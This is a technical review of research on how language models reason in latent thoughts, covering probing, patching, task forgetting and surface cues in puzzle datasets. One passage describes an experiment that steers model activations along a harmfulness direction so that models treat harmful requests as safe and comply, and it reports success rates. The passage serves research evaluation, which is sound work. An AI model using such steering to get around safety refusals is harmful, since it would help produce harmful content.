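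In the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first action and ran the model again. At one layer, they then restored the original vectors for the first few positions and checked whether the original answer came back. In the four-swap example, restoring the first position is enough before any layer has run. After one layer of an associative scan, the effect of the first swap has reached the second position, so the researcher has to restore the first two. After two layers, it has reached the fourth position, so the researcher has to restore all four. In a sequential solver, the effect would have reached only the third position after two layers.

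The trained models followed the doubling pattern, except that parity-first models behaved differently from about the third to fifth layer onward if the changed action also changed the parity of the result. Restoring part of the sequence after that point brought back some information about the original arrangement but left the parity wrong. When the parity was the same in both runs, the two types of model gave the same curve, so an experiment that used only such pairs would have missed the difference.

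The two types also fail differently on long sequences. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement drops at the same length. Parity-first models still get the parity right at some lengths where they get the arrangement wrong, and they generally do worse on long sequences.

Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative scan if they were pretrained and the parity-first method if they weren't. In some cases, changing only the order of the training examples changed which method the model learned.

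Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned. Training first on parity alone led to the parity-first method, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the scan. Training first on next-token prediction, with documents in which some permutations tended to occur together, always led to the scan. Random documents had no effect, which suggests that the statistical structure made the difference. When training started with short sequences and lengthened them, two of five GPT-2 runs learned the scan and three learned the parity-first method. A finding from one trained model may therefore not hold for another, even if both were trained on the same task with the same recipe.

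### What each algorithm predicts

The table lists what each algorithm, by its definition, predicts for the small graph, with three latent thoughts, and for the four-swap sequence. A model that uses an algorithm must match its predictions, but a match isn't enough to show that the model uses it, because the model may use a method that nobody has listed. Li and colleagues make the same reservation about their own tests. A model may also combine several algorithms, as the six-layer tree model did, and match different rows on different puzzles.

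Removing b from the first thought should stop both a parallel search and a single-path search from reaching t in time, but adding a fourth thought could distinguish them. In the superposition construction, r is still in the vector, so the link r→b would restore b one step late and the fourth thought would recover t, while a solver that held only b would have nothing left to continue from.

| Algorithm | What should be decodable | What should change the answer |
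|---|---|---|
| Parallel search by superposition | Thought 1: r, a, b. Thought 2: also c and d, with equal weight. Thought 3: also t. | Removing b from thought 1, unless the model gets a fourth thought. Removing c from thought 2 should do nothing. |
| Following one path | b, then d, then t, without a or c | Replacing b with u in thought 1, which should lead to v |
| Backward chaining, one link per thought | d, then b, then r | Replacing d with u in thought 1, so that the trace from t no longer reaches r |
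| Answer found while processing the question | t in every thought, with no progression | Changing vectors at the question's positions. Removing the latent thoughts should do nothing. |
| Sequential state tracking | BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB at successive steps | Replacing CBA with ABC after the third swap, which should give ACB |
| Associative scan | At the last position, the combined rule for two swaps after one layer and for all four after two | Replacing the rule for the last two swaps with "change nothing", which should give BCA. Replacing the third arrangement should do nothing. |
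| Parity first | "Even" at an early layer, and the exact arrangement only later | Reversing the parity, which should give BAC, ACB or CBA |
| Fixed-depth method for three objects | Parity and arrangement by the same layer for any length | Changing earlier positions before that layer, but not after it |

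## Setting the number of steps and how much each step forgets

In polynomial iteration, the length of the list sets the number of updates between the question and the answer, and the modulus affects how much of the earlier state each update preserves. Liang and Pan varied both to see when CODI works through the intermediate states and when it skips them.

Their default rule is sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50). They call each update a hop, so a two-hop puzzle has three inputs, one real intermediate state (s₂) and the answer, s₃. The model is a transformer with three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent thoughts. They trained it for 1,000 epochs on lists of every length up to the longest in the task, and applied CODI's matching loss at a marker just before the answer.

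### Two hops

On two-hop puzzles, the logit lens gives the correct s₂ a mean probability between 0.359 and 0.709 across the six latent thoughts, compared with 0.02 for a uniform guess. Linear probes decode s₂ almost perfectly at the same positions, and they can also decode it after the second layer at the marker that starts the latent thoughts. The model has therefore computed its only intermediate state before it produces the first thought, and the thoughts store s₂ and pass it on.

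To test which positions matter, Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it modulo 50, then copied in vectors from the original run. With x₂ corrupted, copying the start marker's vector after the second layer restored every answer. Copying the first latent thought restored about 80% of answers and the second about 70% at the earlier layers, but copying later thoughts restored none. With x₃ corrupted, copying latent thoughts never helped, while copying the answer marker's vector after the second layer restored every answer. Probes also fail to find x₃ in the latent thoughts, and several attention heads attend directly to x₃ from the markers that follow the thoughts. The last input therefore bypasses the latent thoughts and is combined with s₂ at the answer marker.

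Another experiment used pairs of puzzles, A and B, with the same x₃ but different values of s₂. Copying B's vector into A at the start marker changed the answer to B's in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first thought, 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth, even though the lens can still read s₂ there. Because A and B share x₃, the swap alone can't show whether the copied vector held B's s₂ or B's finished answer. The patching results make a finished answer unlikely, since the latent thoughts carry no usable trace of x₃. Pairs with different x₃ would test this directly, because if the vector holds s₂, the answer should combine B's s₂ with A's x₃ and match neither original answer.

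When Liang and Pan also blocked the answer marker's attention to the latent thoughts and the markers on either side of them, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. Restoring attention to the start marker alone raised it only to 4.9%, but restoring attention to any one of the first four thoughts raised it to between 80% and 97%. The start marker matters because the thoughts get s₂ from it, and the answer marker then gets s₂ from the thoughts. Replacing a late thought has no effect, probably because the earlier thoughts still hold copies of the original value.

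### Three hops and more

With three hops there are two intermediate states. In most runs, s₂ became readable early in the latent thoughts and s₃ near the marker that ends them. Patching gave the same order. Clean vectors from the first few thoughts repaired a spoiled x₁ or x₂, but a spoiled x₃ had to be repaired at the end marker and a spoiled x₄ at the answer marker. This is the study's best evidence that computation advances during the latent thoughts. But in some runs only s₃ was readable.

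The pattern changed at four hops. In tasks of 4, 5, 7, 9 and 31 hops, Liang and Pan usually found only the last intermediate state, sₙ, in the latent thoughts. Sometimes they could read the last two, in order. In a five-hop task, for example, s₄ appeared in the early thoughts and s₅ towards the end. They could not read the earlier states at the input positions either. The last input still reached the answer by a separate route.

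Being able to read sₙ does not show how the model obtained it, since sₙ depends on every input before it and takes almost as much work to compute as the answer. Liang and Pan suggest that the model predicts sₙ in the latent thoughts and applies the last update at the answer marker. The prediction is often wrong. A model trained on lists of up to 32 inputs answered 44% correctly, averaged over all lengths.

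### How an update forgets

Liang and Pan explain the missing early states by how much the task forgets. Suppose two states, s and s′, give the same result when multiplied by x modulo m. Then x(s − s′) is a multiple of m. Let d = gcd(x, m), the greatest common divisor of x and m. Dividing by d shows that (x/d)(s − s′) is a multiple of m/d. Since x/d and m/d share no factor greater than 1, s − s′ must be a multiple of m/d. For any given s, exactly d of the m possible values of s′ satisfy this, so each update merges d states into one. Adding the constant afterwards shifts all the results equally and merges nothing.

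With the inputs 7, 10 and 3, the states modulo 50 are 7, 21 (from 71) and 14 (from 64). The multiplier 10 and the modulus 50 have a greatest common divisor of 10, so ten starting values (2, 7, 12 and so on up to 47) all lead to 21. A solver therefore needs only the first input's remainder when divided by 5, which is 2. The multiplier 3 shares no factor with 50, so the second update doesn't merge any more values.

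Modulo 41, the same inputs give 7, 30 and 9, and only the starting value 7 leads to 30. Because 41 is prime and the inputs run from 1 to 40, no input shares a factor with 41. Every update is therefore reversible, and two different states remain different after the same update.

How far back is the last update that forgets something? Let u be the share of inputs that have no factor in common with m. The chance that the last k updates are all reversible is uᵏ, so on a long list the expected length of this final run is

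u + u² + u³ + … = u/(1 − u).

Modulo 50, 20 of the 49 possible inputs are reversible, so the expected run is 20/29, or about 0.69 updates. Modulo 41, every input is reversible (u = 1), so the run covers the whole list. Liang and Pan conclude that the answer modulo 50 depends mostly on a coarse summary of the past and the last few updates, so a model can do fairly well without tracking every state. With a prime modulus, it has to preserve the full state at every step. In their experiments, even sₙ was no longer readable at m = 41, and accuracy fell sharply at all three prime moduli.

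### What ten moduli show

The figure of 0.69 exaggerates how quickly the task loses information about earlier states. Modulo 50, 20 of the 29 inputs that lose any information only merge states in pairs, which leaves 25 possible values. A better measure is the number of updates needed to erase an earlier state completely. Several updates in a row turn a state s into P·s + c, where P is the product of their multipliers and c depends only on the inputs. They erase s once P is a multiple of m. For example, modulo 50, updates with multipliers 10 and then 5 give 6 for every s.

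The table gives both measures, calculated for inputs drawn uniformly from 1 to m − 1, beside the accuracies Liang and Pan report for lists of up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Expected final run of reversible updates | Mean updates to erase the past | Written steps | CODI | No reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.52 | 6.0 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 45 | 1.20 | 7.8 | 100.0% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
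| 42 | 0.41 | 9.1 | 100.0% | 66.4% | 35.7% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 10.4 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 44 | 0.87 | 14.8 | 97.3% | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 49 | 7.00 | 16.0 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 46 | 0.96 | 45.1 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 41 | Whole list | Never | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 | Whole list | Never | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 | Whole list | Never | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |

CODI does badly on the composite moduli 46 and 49, which doesn't fit the sharp split between prime and composite moduli that Liang and Pan describe. Time to erasure explains both results. Since 46 is 2 · 23, an even multiplier merges states in pairs but leaves the remainder modulo 23 intact. Only the input 23 erases that remainder, and it comes up on average once in 45 draws. For most of the list, the task modulo 46 is therefore about as hard as one with the prime modulus 23. The length of the final reversible run doesn't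 explain the poor result on 46, because that run is shorter for 46 than for 45, where CODI does four times as well.

Across the seven composite moduli, CODI's accuracy falls as the time to erasure increases, without exception. This supports the idea that forgetting makes the task easier for CODI. But the model with no reasoning steps shows the same pattern, so the effect isn't specific to latent thoughts. It may apply to any small model that has to compute the answer without writing down the states.

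### The same test without arithmetic

Modular arithmetic has structure besides forgetting, so Liang and Pan repeated the test with function composition, their general state-tracking puzzle, using a library of eight functions on 50 states. A reversible function never sends two states to the same one, while a compressive function sends the 50 states to a smaller set, whose size the generator picks at random between 1 and 49. Once two states have merged, later functions can't separate them, so the number of distinguishable histories can't exceed the size of the smallest set produced along the way.

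The researchers varied the share of reversible functions from none to all. With two, three or four hops, CODI's latent thoughts showed the intermediate states in order, even when every function was reversible. Patching on the two- and three-hop puzzles again showed that the latent thoughts carried the intermediate state, while the last function went directly to the answer marker. With seven or nine hops, the lens showed only the last intermediate state if the library contained compressive functions, and did not reliably show even that state if all eight functions were reversible.

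Results at five hops fell in between. The full sequence of states was readable when all the functions were compressive, only the late states when the library was mixed, and none when every function was reversible. This complicates the idea that forgetting simply lets the model skip early states, since the task that forgets most produced the most complete sequence. Liang and Pan propose a trade-off between the model's capacity and the task's difficulty, in which a model computes every step if the task is easy enough for it. On a harder task, it relies on only the late states if the task forgets, and otherwise fails.

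This fits the pattern, but without an independent measure of "easy enough", we can't yet use the proposal to predict where the change will occur. Each setting also used only one small library of random functions, and another library with the same share of reversible functions could move the boundary.

### Changing the budget, the model and the training

A model with six latent thoughts can't use a separate thought for each of the 30 intermediate states in a 31-hop puzzle. Liang and Pan tried budgets of 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 20 thoughts at that length. They also varied the model from two to seven layers and from two to eight attention heads. In nearly all cases, only the last one or two states were readable. Changing the added constant from 1 to 3 or 4 made no difference.

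These ablations show that a moderately larger budget of latent thoughts doesn't make CODI reveal more steps modulo 50. They are weaker evidence about whether the budget limits the model, since even 20 thoughts are fewer than the 30 intermediate states. The case for a shortage of latent thoughts is strongest at a prime modulus, but the budget and architecture tests used only m = 50, where the model can get some answers right without a full computation.

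The training losses mattered more. The late states stayed readable without the loss that matches the student's vectors to the teacher's. Removing both that loss and the teacher's training on written steps made them unreadable, although the amount forgotten at each step of the task was unchanged. Liang and Pan infer that learning to write the states leads the shared network to represent them, and that the student then compresses what the network has learned.

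Even a model trained only on final answers can represent every step. In a three-layer transformer with no reasoning steps, the lens detected each state of a five-hop puzzle at the position of the next input. In a five-layer version, it detected almost none of them. When a task's steps forget earlier information, a model can therefore skip the early states but doesn't have to, and whether it does depends partly on its training and architecture. The lemmas describe the task, not the training, and *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the causes of such compression and shortcuts as still unexplained.

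### Missing steps or failed training

If no states are readable at a prime modulus, latent thoughts may be unable to carry a state that never loses information. It's also possible that this model never learned the task, in which case there was no successful computation to find.

CODI's scores support the second reading. Suppose a model gets every list of one or two inputs right and guesses on the other 30 lengths. If all lengths count equally, it should score 8.5% at m = 41, 8.4% at m = 43 and 8.2% at m = 47. CODI scored 8.7%, 8.6% and 8.3%. Other patterns of errors could give the same totals, but the match suggests that CODI learned to apply the update once but not to chain two updates. If we fail to find sₙ in such a model's latent thoughts, we learn little about how a successful model would work.

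Liang and Pan also found that the latent path collapsed at m = 41 on separately trained two-hop puzzles. Those puzzles have one intermediate state and the model has six latent thoughts, so a shortage of thoughts can't explain the collapse. The update rule was also learnable, because the model with written steps scored 100% at m = 41. (At m = 43 even that model scored only 28.7%, so training at a prime modulus can fail even when the steps are written out.) CODI seems not to have learned how to pass a state from one update to the next through vectors.

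CODI handled four reversible hops in function composition, so latent steps can be readable without forgetting. The difference between that task and the one using the update rule modulo 41 may be due to the amount to learn. Eight functions on 50 states have 400 entries, while the update rule has 1,640 combinations of state and input.

A task that never forgets is also likely to be harder to learn. At a prime modulus, changing any one input changes the answer unless the state before it is zero. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers can represent functions this sensitive only with brittle weight settings, where a small change usually produces a less sensitive function. The standard example is parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones), because flipping any bit flips the answer. This sensitivity stops a solver from ignoring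 early inputs but also makes a solution hard to find in training, so changing the modulus affects both.

Theory suggests that the order of training examples can greatly change how many are needed. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) considers chains of k permutations of N objects, in which no step loses information. A broad class of learners trained only on final answers needs exponentially many examples in k. If training starts with short chains and doubles their length at each stage, a number polynomial in N and k is enough. For latent thoughts, *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) proves that compressing steps into unsupervised vectors makes learning exponentially less efficient as more inputs interact, and proposes aligning the vectors with the written steps to prevent this.

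Experiments with other training methods show that latent thoughts can handle updates that never forget. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model on the parity of 10 bits hidden among 20, adding one input position and one latent thought at each stage. Accuracy stayed close to 100% through all 20 stages, while the accuracy of a model trained in the same stages without latent thoughts fell steadily. Parity has only two states, so the model had much less to track than it would with 41 states.

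Their graph-search experiment isolates the effect of training more clearly. A two-layer model trained from the start on the hardest puzzles with the full number of latent thoughts scored 47.8%, where chance was 50%. The same architecture reached 99.9% when the puzzles got harder as the number of thoughts increased. Someone who examined only the first model might have concluded that latent thoughts can't do the task. Liang and Pan trained on shorter lists too, but always gave their model six thoughts.

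*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this mistake by training every model to 100% accuracy on the lengths in its training data before testing it on longer ones. Its method turns short written thoughts into vectors and adds these to the input, with direct supervision for each thought. After training on sequences of at most 10 parity updates, it scored 98.4% on sequences of 10 to 100. The supervision makes this a different case from CODI, but the precaution would work for any latent reasoning model.

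Two changes to polynomial iteration would separate forgetting from other effects of the modulus. Using only the 20 reversible inputs modulo 50 would stop the forgetting without changing the modulus. Allowing 0 as an input modulo 41 would introduce forgetting, because multiplying by 0 resets the state to 1. If about one input in ten were 0, earlier inputs would affect the state for roughly as long as they do modulo 50. Neither change would separate forgetting from ease of learning, which would require a model that answers long lists correctly at a prime modulus, perhaps after training in stages. Its vectors would have to preserve the full state in some form, so a probe that found no intermediate states would be evidence of a different algorithm.

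## Finding and removing surface cues to the answer

A model can answer a generated puzzle correctly without any search or deduction if the generator leaves a clue to the answer in the text. In one ProsQA puzzle that Cui and colleagues use as an example, the question is whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Two statements end in "boompus" and one ends in "gerpus". The answer is gerpus, which is four links from Eva by way of zumpus, jompus and terpus. But a model that ignored Eva and always picked the option that appears at the end of fewer statements would also answer gerpus.

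A surface cue is a feature like this, which predicts the answer but has nothing to do with the task's rule. Cui and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, for any correct answer that doesn't depend on the latent thoughts. They suspect that surface cues cause such shortcuts on ProsQA, but they don't identify a specific cue. Relying on a surface cue and not using the latent thoughts can occur separately. A model could run a proper search while it reads the question and then answer without using its latent thoughts, or it could use its latent thoughts to count links.

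### How the generator leaks the answer

Cheng and Zhang found two cues in graphs that follow ProsQA's generation procedure. Correct candidates tend to have a lower in-degree (number of incoming links) than incorrect ones. At the first step, the starting node's neighbours that lead to the correct candidate tend to have a lower in-degree and a higher out-degree (number of outgoing links) than the other neighbours.

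In Tom's question from the first section, the candidate answers, lempus and scrompus, have one incoming link each, so a solver can't tell which is correct by counting those links. But Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and terpus has four outgoing links while dumpus has none, so a solver can choose terpus as the first step without knowing where it leads.

Cheng and Zhang don't trace these patterns to particular lines of the generator, but its design may explain them. The correct candidate has to be at least three links from the start. Each extra parent could give a node a shorter route, so the nodes that qualify will tend to have few parents. The wrong candidate only has to be unreachable. A first step that begins a long route was probably added to the graph early, when there were few possible parents and many later nodes could still attach to it.

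### Which data contain the cues

Cheng and Zhang built their own version of the task, ProsQA-Ext. They write that they controlled its graphs so that "no superficial features can be exploited" to find the answer, and that such features give about 50% accuracy. But they also report that the degree cues are inherited from ProsQA. They claim that ProsQA-Ext as a whole has no such cues, although its parts were built differently.

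The training set has 400,000 puzzles of three to six links. Its graphs are new, but a quota keeps their size, route length, starting node and number of shortest routes close to ProsQA's. The test set for the same lengths reuses the released ProsQA graphs. In both sets, Cheng and Zhang randomised the names, the order of the statements and the order of the two candidates. Randomising these doesn't change how many links a node has, so the puzzles almost certainly contain the degree cues.

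For puzzles with chains of 7 to 12 links, a new program builds two separate chains of equal length and attaches side nodes to each. It then adds links that end at side nodes until the graph has 38 links. Finally, it picks one chain, writes a question about its first node and offers the ends of both chains as the candidates. Each candidate has exactly one incoming link, and the program builds both chains in the same way before it picks one, so the 50% claim is justified here for any cue based only on the candidates.

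The extra links still leave a cue along the route. Every later node on a chain has exactly one incoming link, while a side node can have several, so a solver that always moved to the neighbour with the fewest incoming links would often stay on the chain.

### Changing the cue while keeping the answer

A model may not use a cue that appears in the data. To test whether it does, Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer model from scratch and gave them matched pairs of puzzles with the same answer but opposite cues.

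The candidate test changes which candidate has more incoming links. Suppose the small graph from earlier sections, with links r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→t and u→v, also has a link w→x that is unconnected to r. Changing w→x to w→t gives t two incoming links and v one, while changing it to w→v reverses the counts. In both versions r is a t, and the proof still runs through b and d. The choice of link matters because changing a→c to a→v would make both candidates correct, and changing it to a→t would create a shorter proof.

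In the first-step test, the starting node has two neighbours, and only one leads to the correct candidate. Cheng and Zhang moved links that aren't part of the proof from one neighbour to the other, so that the correct neighbour has the lower value of in-degree minus out-degree in one version of each pair and the higher value in the other.

| Model | Between question and answer | Effect of the candidate cue | Effect of the first-step cue |
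|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Strong | Little |
| Pause token | Six copies of one learned vector | Strong | Little |
| Chain of thought | The shortest proof, in writing | Minimal | Strong, on both the first step and the answer |
| Full latent | Six latent thoughts, with the question still visible | Much smaller than for direct and pause-token models | Little |
| Bottleneck latent | Six latent thoughts, which are all the model sees when it answers | Much smaller than for direct and pause-token models | Little |

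The chain-of-thought model has to name one of the starting node's neighbours in its first written statement, and it tended to choose the one with the lower in-degree minus out-degree. Training on correct proofs therefore didn't stop it from using a cue to choose its steps. When it reaches the answer, it can probably read the candidate off the end of its own proof, which would explain why the candidate cue hardly affects it.

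The latent models' resistance is good evidence against these two cues, but not against others. Cheng and Zhang also rely on the latent models' better accuracy on longer puzzles and on interventions that suggest a search circuit. These models learned from answers alone, without Coconut's stages, so the matched pairs don't show whether a GPT-2 Coconut model trained on the original ProsQA uses the candidates' in-degree.

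### A rule that solves PrOntoQA without search

Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed a simpler rule that solves every PrOntoQA puzzle. A solver starts at the named entity and keeps moving to the child category that has the most children of its own, until it reaches the one with the property in question. Each child adds a statement to the text, so a model can follow the rule by picking the category that the text mentions most often.

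The rule works on the puzzle about Stella, where the correct chain is zumpus, gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus. Each of these words appears in four statements. The alternative at the first fork, brimpus, appears in three, and the alternatives at the other forks appear in two each. Choosing the word with more mentions at each fork therefore leads to "Every lorpus is floral".

This cue is a particular problem for interpretability because following it produces the right intermediate steps. If a model followed it one category per latent thought, a logit lens could show gorpus, rompus and yumpus in the correct order. The reading would be accurate, and the model would be following the chain, but without comparing branches or looking ahead.

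Stella's puzzle allows an even faster method. Two statements mention the property: "Every lorpus is floral" and "Dumpuses are not floral". No other statement mentions dumpuses, so a solver could discard the second one and answer without following the chain. The PrOntoQA puzzle that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print has the same flaw, though two examples don't show that every puzzle does.

A model can do well on this task without latent thoughts. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and no reasoning steps scored 99.8%. They say that models could exploit the counting rule but do not test whether models do.

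### Whether Coconut encourages shortcuts

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that Coconut's latent thoughts are placeholders that hide a dependence on shortcuts. The evidence comes from experiments that alter the latent thoughts and experiments that plant cues in the training data.

For the first set, they trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, with five latent thoughts. They used linear probes to find a direction in the models' vectors that separates harmful requests from safe ones. The steering test shifts vectors along this direction to make the model treat a harmful request as safe and comply. GPT-4o judges whether it worked. The swap test exchanges reasoning between 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

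| Model | Steering success: written steps | Steering success: latent thoughts | MMLU accuracy before and after swapping written steps | MMLU accuracy before and after swapping latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
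| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Swapping latent thoughts changed between 8% and 23% of answers, while swapping written steps changed between 53% and 75%. In another steering test, Zhang and colleagues tried to give the models a cheerful personality. This worked in 47% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, when they shifted the written steps. When they shifted the latent thoughts, the rate stayed about the same, at 4% to 18%.

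These results show that the latent thoughts had little influence on the tested tasks, which involved harmful requests, personality and exam questions. But the models had learned to use latent thoughts on a different task, PrOntoQA, and the thoughts could still contribute to deductions there. The tuning may also have damaged the models more generally. LLaMA 3's output had a perplexity of 238 after Coconut training, compared with 11 for the untuned model (higher perplexity means less predictable text).

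The comparison with written steps is also uneven, because written reasoning about an exam question often names an option, so swapping it can bring in another question's answer. That would explain why LLaMA 2 and Falcon fell to about 25%, the chance level. The steering test shifts a vector only if the probe rates it as likely to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many latent thoughts met that condition, so some of the failures may be cases where no vector was shifted.

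They also found that latent thoughts lie far from the vocabulary's embeddings in a three-dimensional projection, and take this as a sign that the vectors lack meaning. The latent thoughts were also far from the embeddings without any fine-tuning. But a vector can be far from every word's embedding and still favour particular words under the logit lens.

In the planted-cue experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B with Coconut on MMLU questions in which C was the correct option about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, the model's accuracy fell slightly, and about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data.

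The effect was much larger on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. GPT-4o wrote a passage of at least 400 words about each answer, without connecting it to the question, and the researchers put this passage before the question. A model trained with these passages scored almost 100% when the passage was about the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and nearly zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without them scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

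So Coconut training doesn't protect a model from a strong cue. To show that it makes a model rely more on the cue, we'd need to compare it with a model trained on the same biased data with written steps or with none, and Zhang and colleagues report no such control. They point out that after one epoch, before training introduced any latent thoughts, only 20% of the errors on misleading passages matched the planted answer, and that this rose to nearly 100% from the second epoch. But the second epoch also doubled the model's exposure to the biased data. In Cheng and Zhang's candidate test, which includes such controls, the cue affected the latent models much less than the direct and pause-token models, and hardly affected the chain-of-thought model.

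Zhang and colleagues call their explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts largely speculative. They reproduced the original GPT-2 results, including 34.2% on GSM8k, but didn't run the steering or swap tests on those models. Their results therefore provide little evidence about latent thoughts on the tasks where other researchers have decoded them.

### Checking a new task for cues

Before training a reasoning model, a researcher can train a simple classifier on features that don't reveal the route, such as each candidate's in-degree, out-degree, number of mentions and position in the text. If the classifier beats chance on unseen puzzles, the puzzle generator is producing surface cues to the answer. The classifier's score is also a better baseline than chance, because a latent reasoning model with 80% accuracy is much less impressive if the classifier gets 75%.

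The classifier can only find cues that someone thought to include. To catch others, the researcher can delete the starting entity's name from the question and train an ordinary network on what remains. In ProsQA, either candidate could then be correct, so accuracy above 50% has to come from a cue. This check misses cues to the first step, since the question no longer shows where the route starts.

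A researcher can balance a known cue, for instance by using equal numbers of puzzles in which the correct candidate has more and fewer incoming links. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) explains why this won't remove every cue. Its example is the number of rules in a logic problem. Adding a rule can only make more statements provable, so the number of rules helps predict whether a statement follows from them. Balancing the data removed most of that signal for problems with up to 80 rules. But other features remain, and several can predict the answer together even if none does alone, so nobody can list them all. Building both candidates by the same process and choosing between them afterwards, as in the 7-to-12-link puzzles, removes more cues at once.

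Matched pairs then test whether the trained model uses a particular cue. They can miss a cue that the model uses only when its search fails, because the search will succeed on both versions of an easy puzzle. The pairs should therefore include puzzles that the model sometimes gets wrong. The edits can also produce unusual graphs, which might themselves lower accuracy, so a drop is easier to interpret if reversing the cue also reverses the drop.

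Testing on longer puzzles than the model saw in training can expose cues that nobody has identified, but only if those cues stop working at greater length. The counting rule for PrOntoQA has no built-in limit, and part of the first-step cue survives in Cheng and Zhang's long puzzles. Failure on longer puzzles also doesn't prove that a model relied on a cue. Cheng and Zhang's chain-of-thought model did worst on the long puzzles, but it also had to write longer proofs than any it had seen, which could cause errors even in a model that had learned to search.

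## Training the model and checking that it needs its latent thoughts

Decoding a latent thought is of little use if the model would give the same answer without it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes latent thoughts as "widely treated as an active scratchpad the model consults during inference". On ProsQA, that assumption holds for only some Coconut models, depending on how researchers trained them.

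### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, using Coconut's training stages. They then removed the latent thoughts and took as the model's answer whichever of the two candidates it gave the higher probability. GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA both with and without its latent thoughts, and the largest drop among the four models was 1.0 point. A GPT-2 trained to write out its steps scored only 85.3%.

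The exceptions were 17 of the 500 test puzzles, which GPT-2 got right with its latent thoughts and wrong without them. On most puzzles, the logit lens gave the target most of the probability from the start. On these 17, the target got only 25% to 35% and unrelated nodes got about 70%, so the model had apparently not settled on an answer by the end of the question.

The small models trained from scratch on the simplified 40-symbol puzzles behaved very differently. The two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without its latent thoughts. At the intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but wrong neighbours also had substantial probability. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues interpret this as a sign of superposition.

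The correct next node's lead is less informative than it looks, because the model was trained to produce it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the recipe of Zhu and colleagues, which trains the model at stage i to name the i-th node of the route after i latent thoughts. The share that goes to wrong neighbours is more informative, because no training target included them as the next step for that puzzle.

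Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models differ because pretraining teaches a network to commit to a single token in its last layers. They saw the same commitment in a 32-billion-parameter model that received mixtures of token embeddings without further training. But when they trained a small model first on written steps and then with latent thoughts, its probabilities still moved along the route, so learning to predict written steps isn't enough to produce the fine-tuned pattern.

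### What a score of 13.8% means

The 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and it appears to come from a run that scored unusually low. Over three random seeds, the two-layer model averaged 96.0% with latent thoughts and 30.9% without them.

A better baseline is a network of the same size trained to answer directly. Zhu and colleagues trained one on their version of the task, and it scored about 75%. Compared with that baseline, latent thoughts add roughly 20 points to a two-layer network's score. The rest of the drop, from 75% to 31%, shows only that this model never learned to answer without them.

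In the training recipe, the marker that requests the answer comes after one latent thought for each step of the route, which means three or four thoughts. Removing them puts the marker directly after the question, a sequence that did not occur in training. Because the model had learned to name early nodes after few thoughts, it may have answered with a node near the start instead of either candidate. Comparing only the two candidates' probabilities, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did for the fine-tuned models, would show whether the model still gave the right one a higher probability.

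The fine-tuned models had never been trained to answer without reasoning steps either, yet their accuracy hardly changed. Their result is the more convincing of the two, because an unfamiliar state could explain wrong answers but not correct ones.

### Depth and width

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the number of layers and the width of the vectors. The table gives their averages over three seeds. The narrower models all have about 15 million parameters, the same as the two-layer model.

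| Layers | Vector width | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 768 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 768 | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 71.7% | 54.4% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

At a fixed number of parameters, accuracy falls from 96.0% to 72.4% as the models get deeper and narrower. In these runs depth alone accounts for nearly all of the decline, although Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute it to width. The twelve-layer model at the full width of 768 did no better than the narrower twelve-layer model, and the two eight-layer models differed in accuracy by less than two points.

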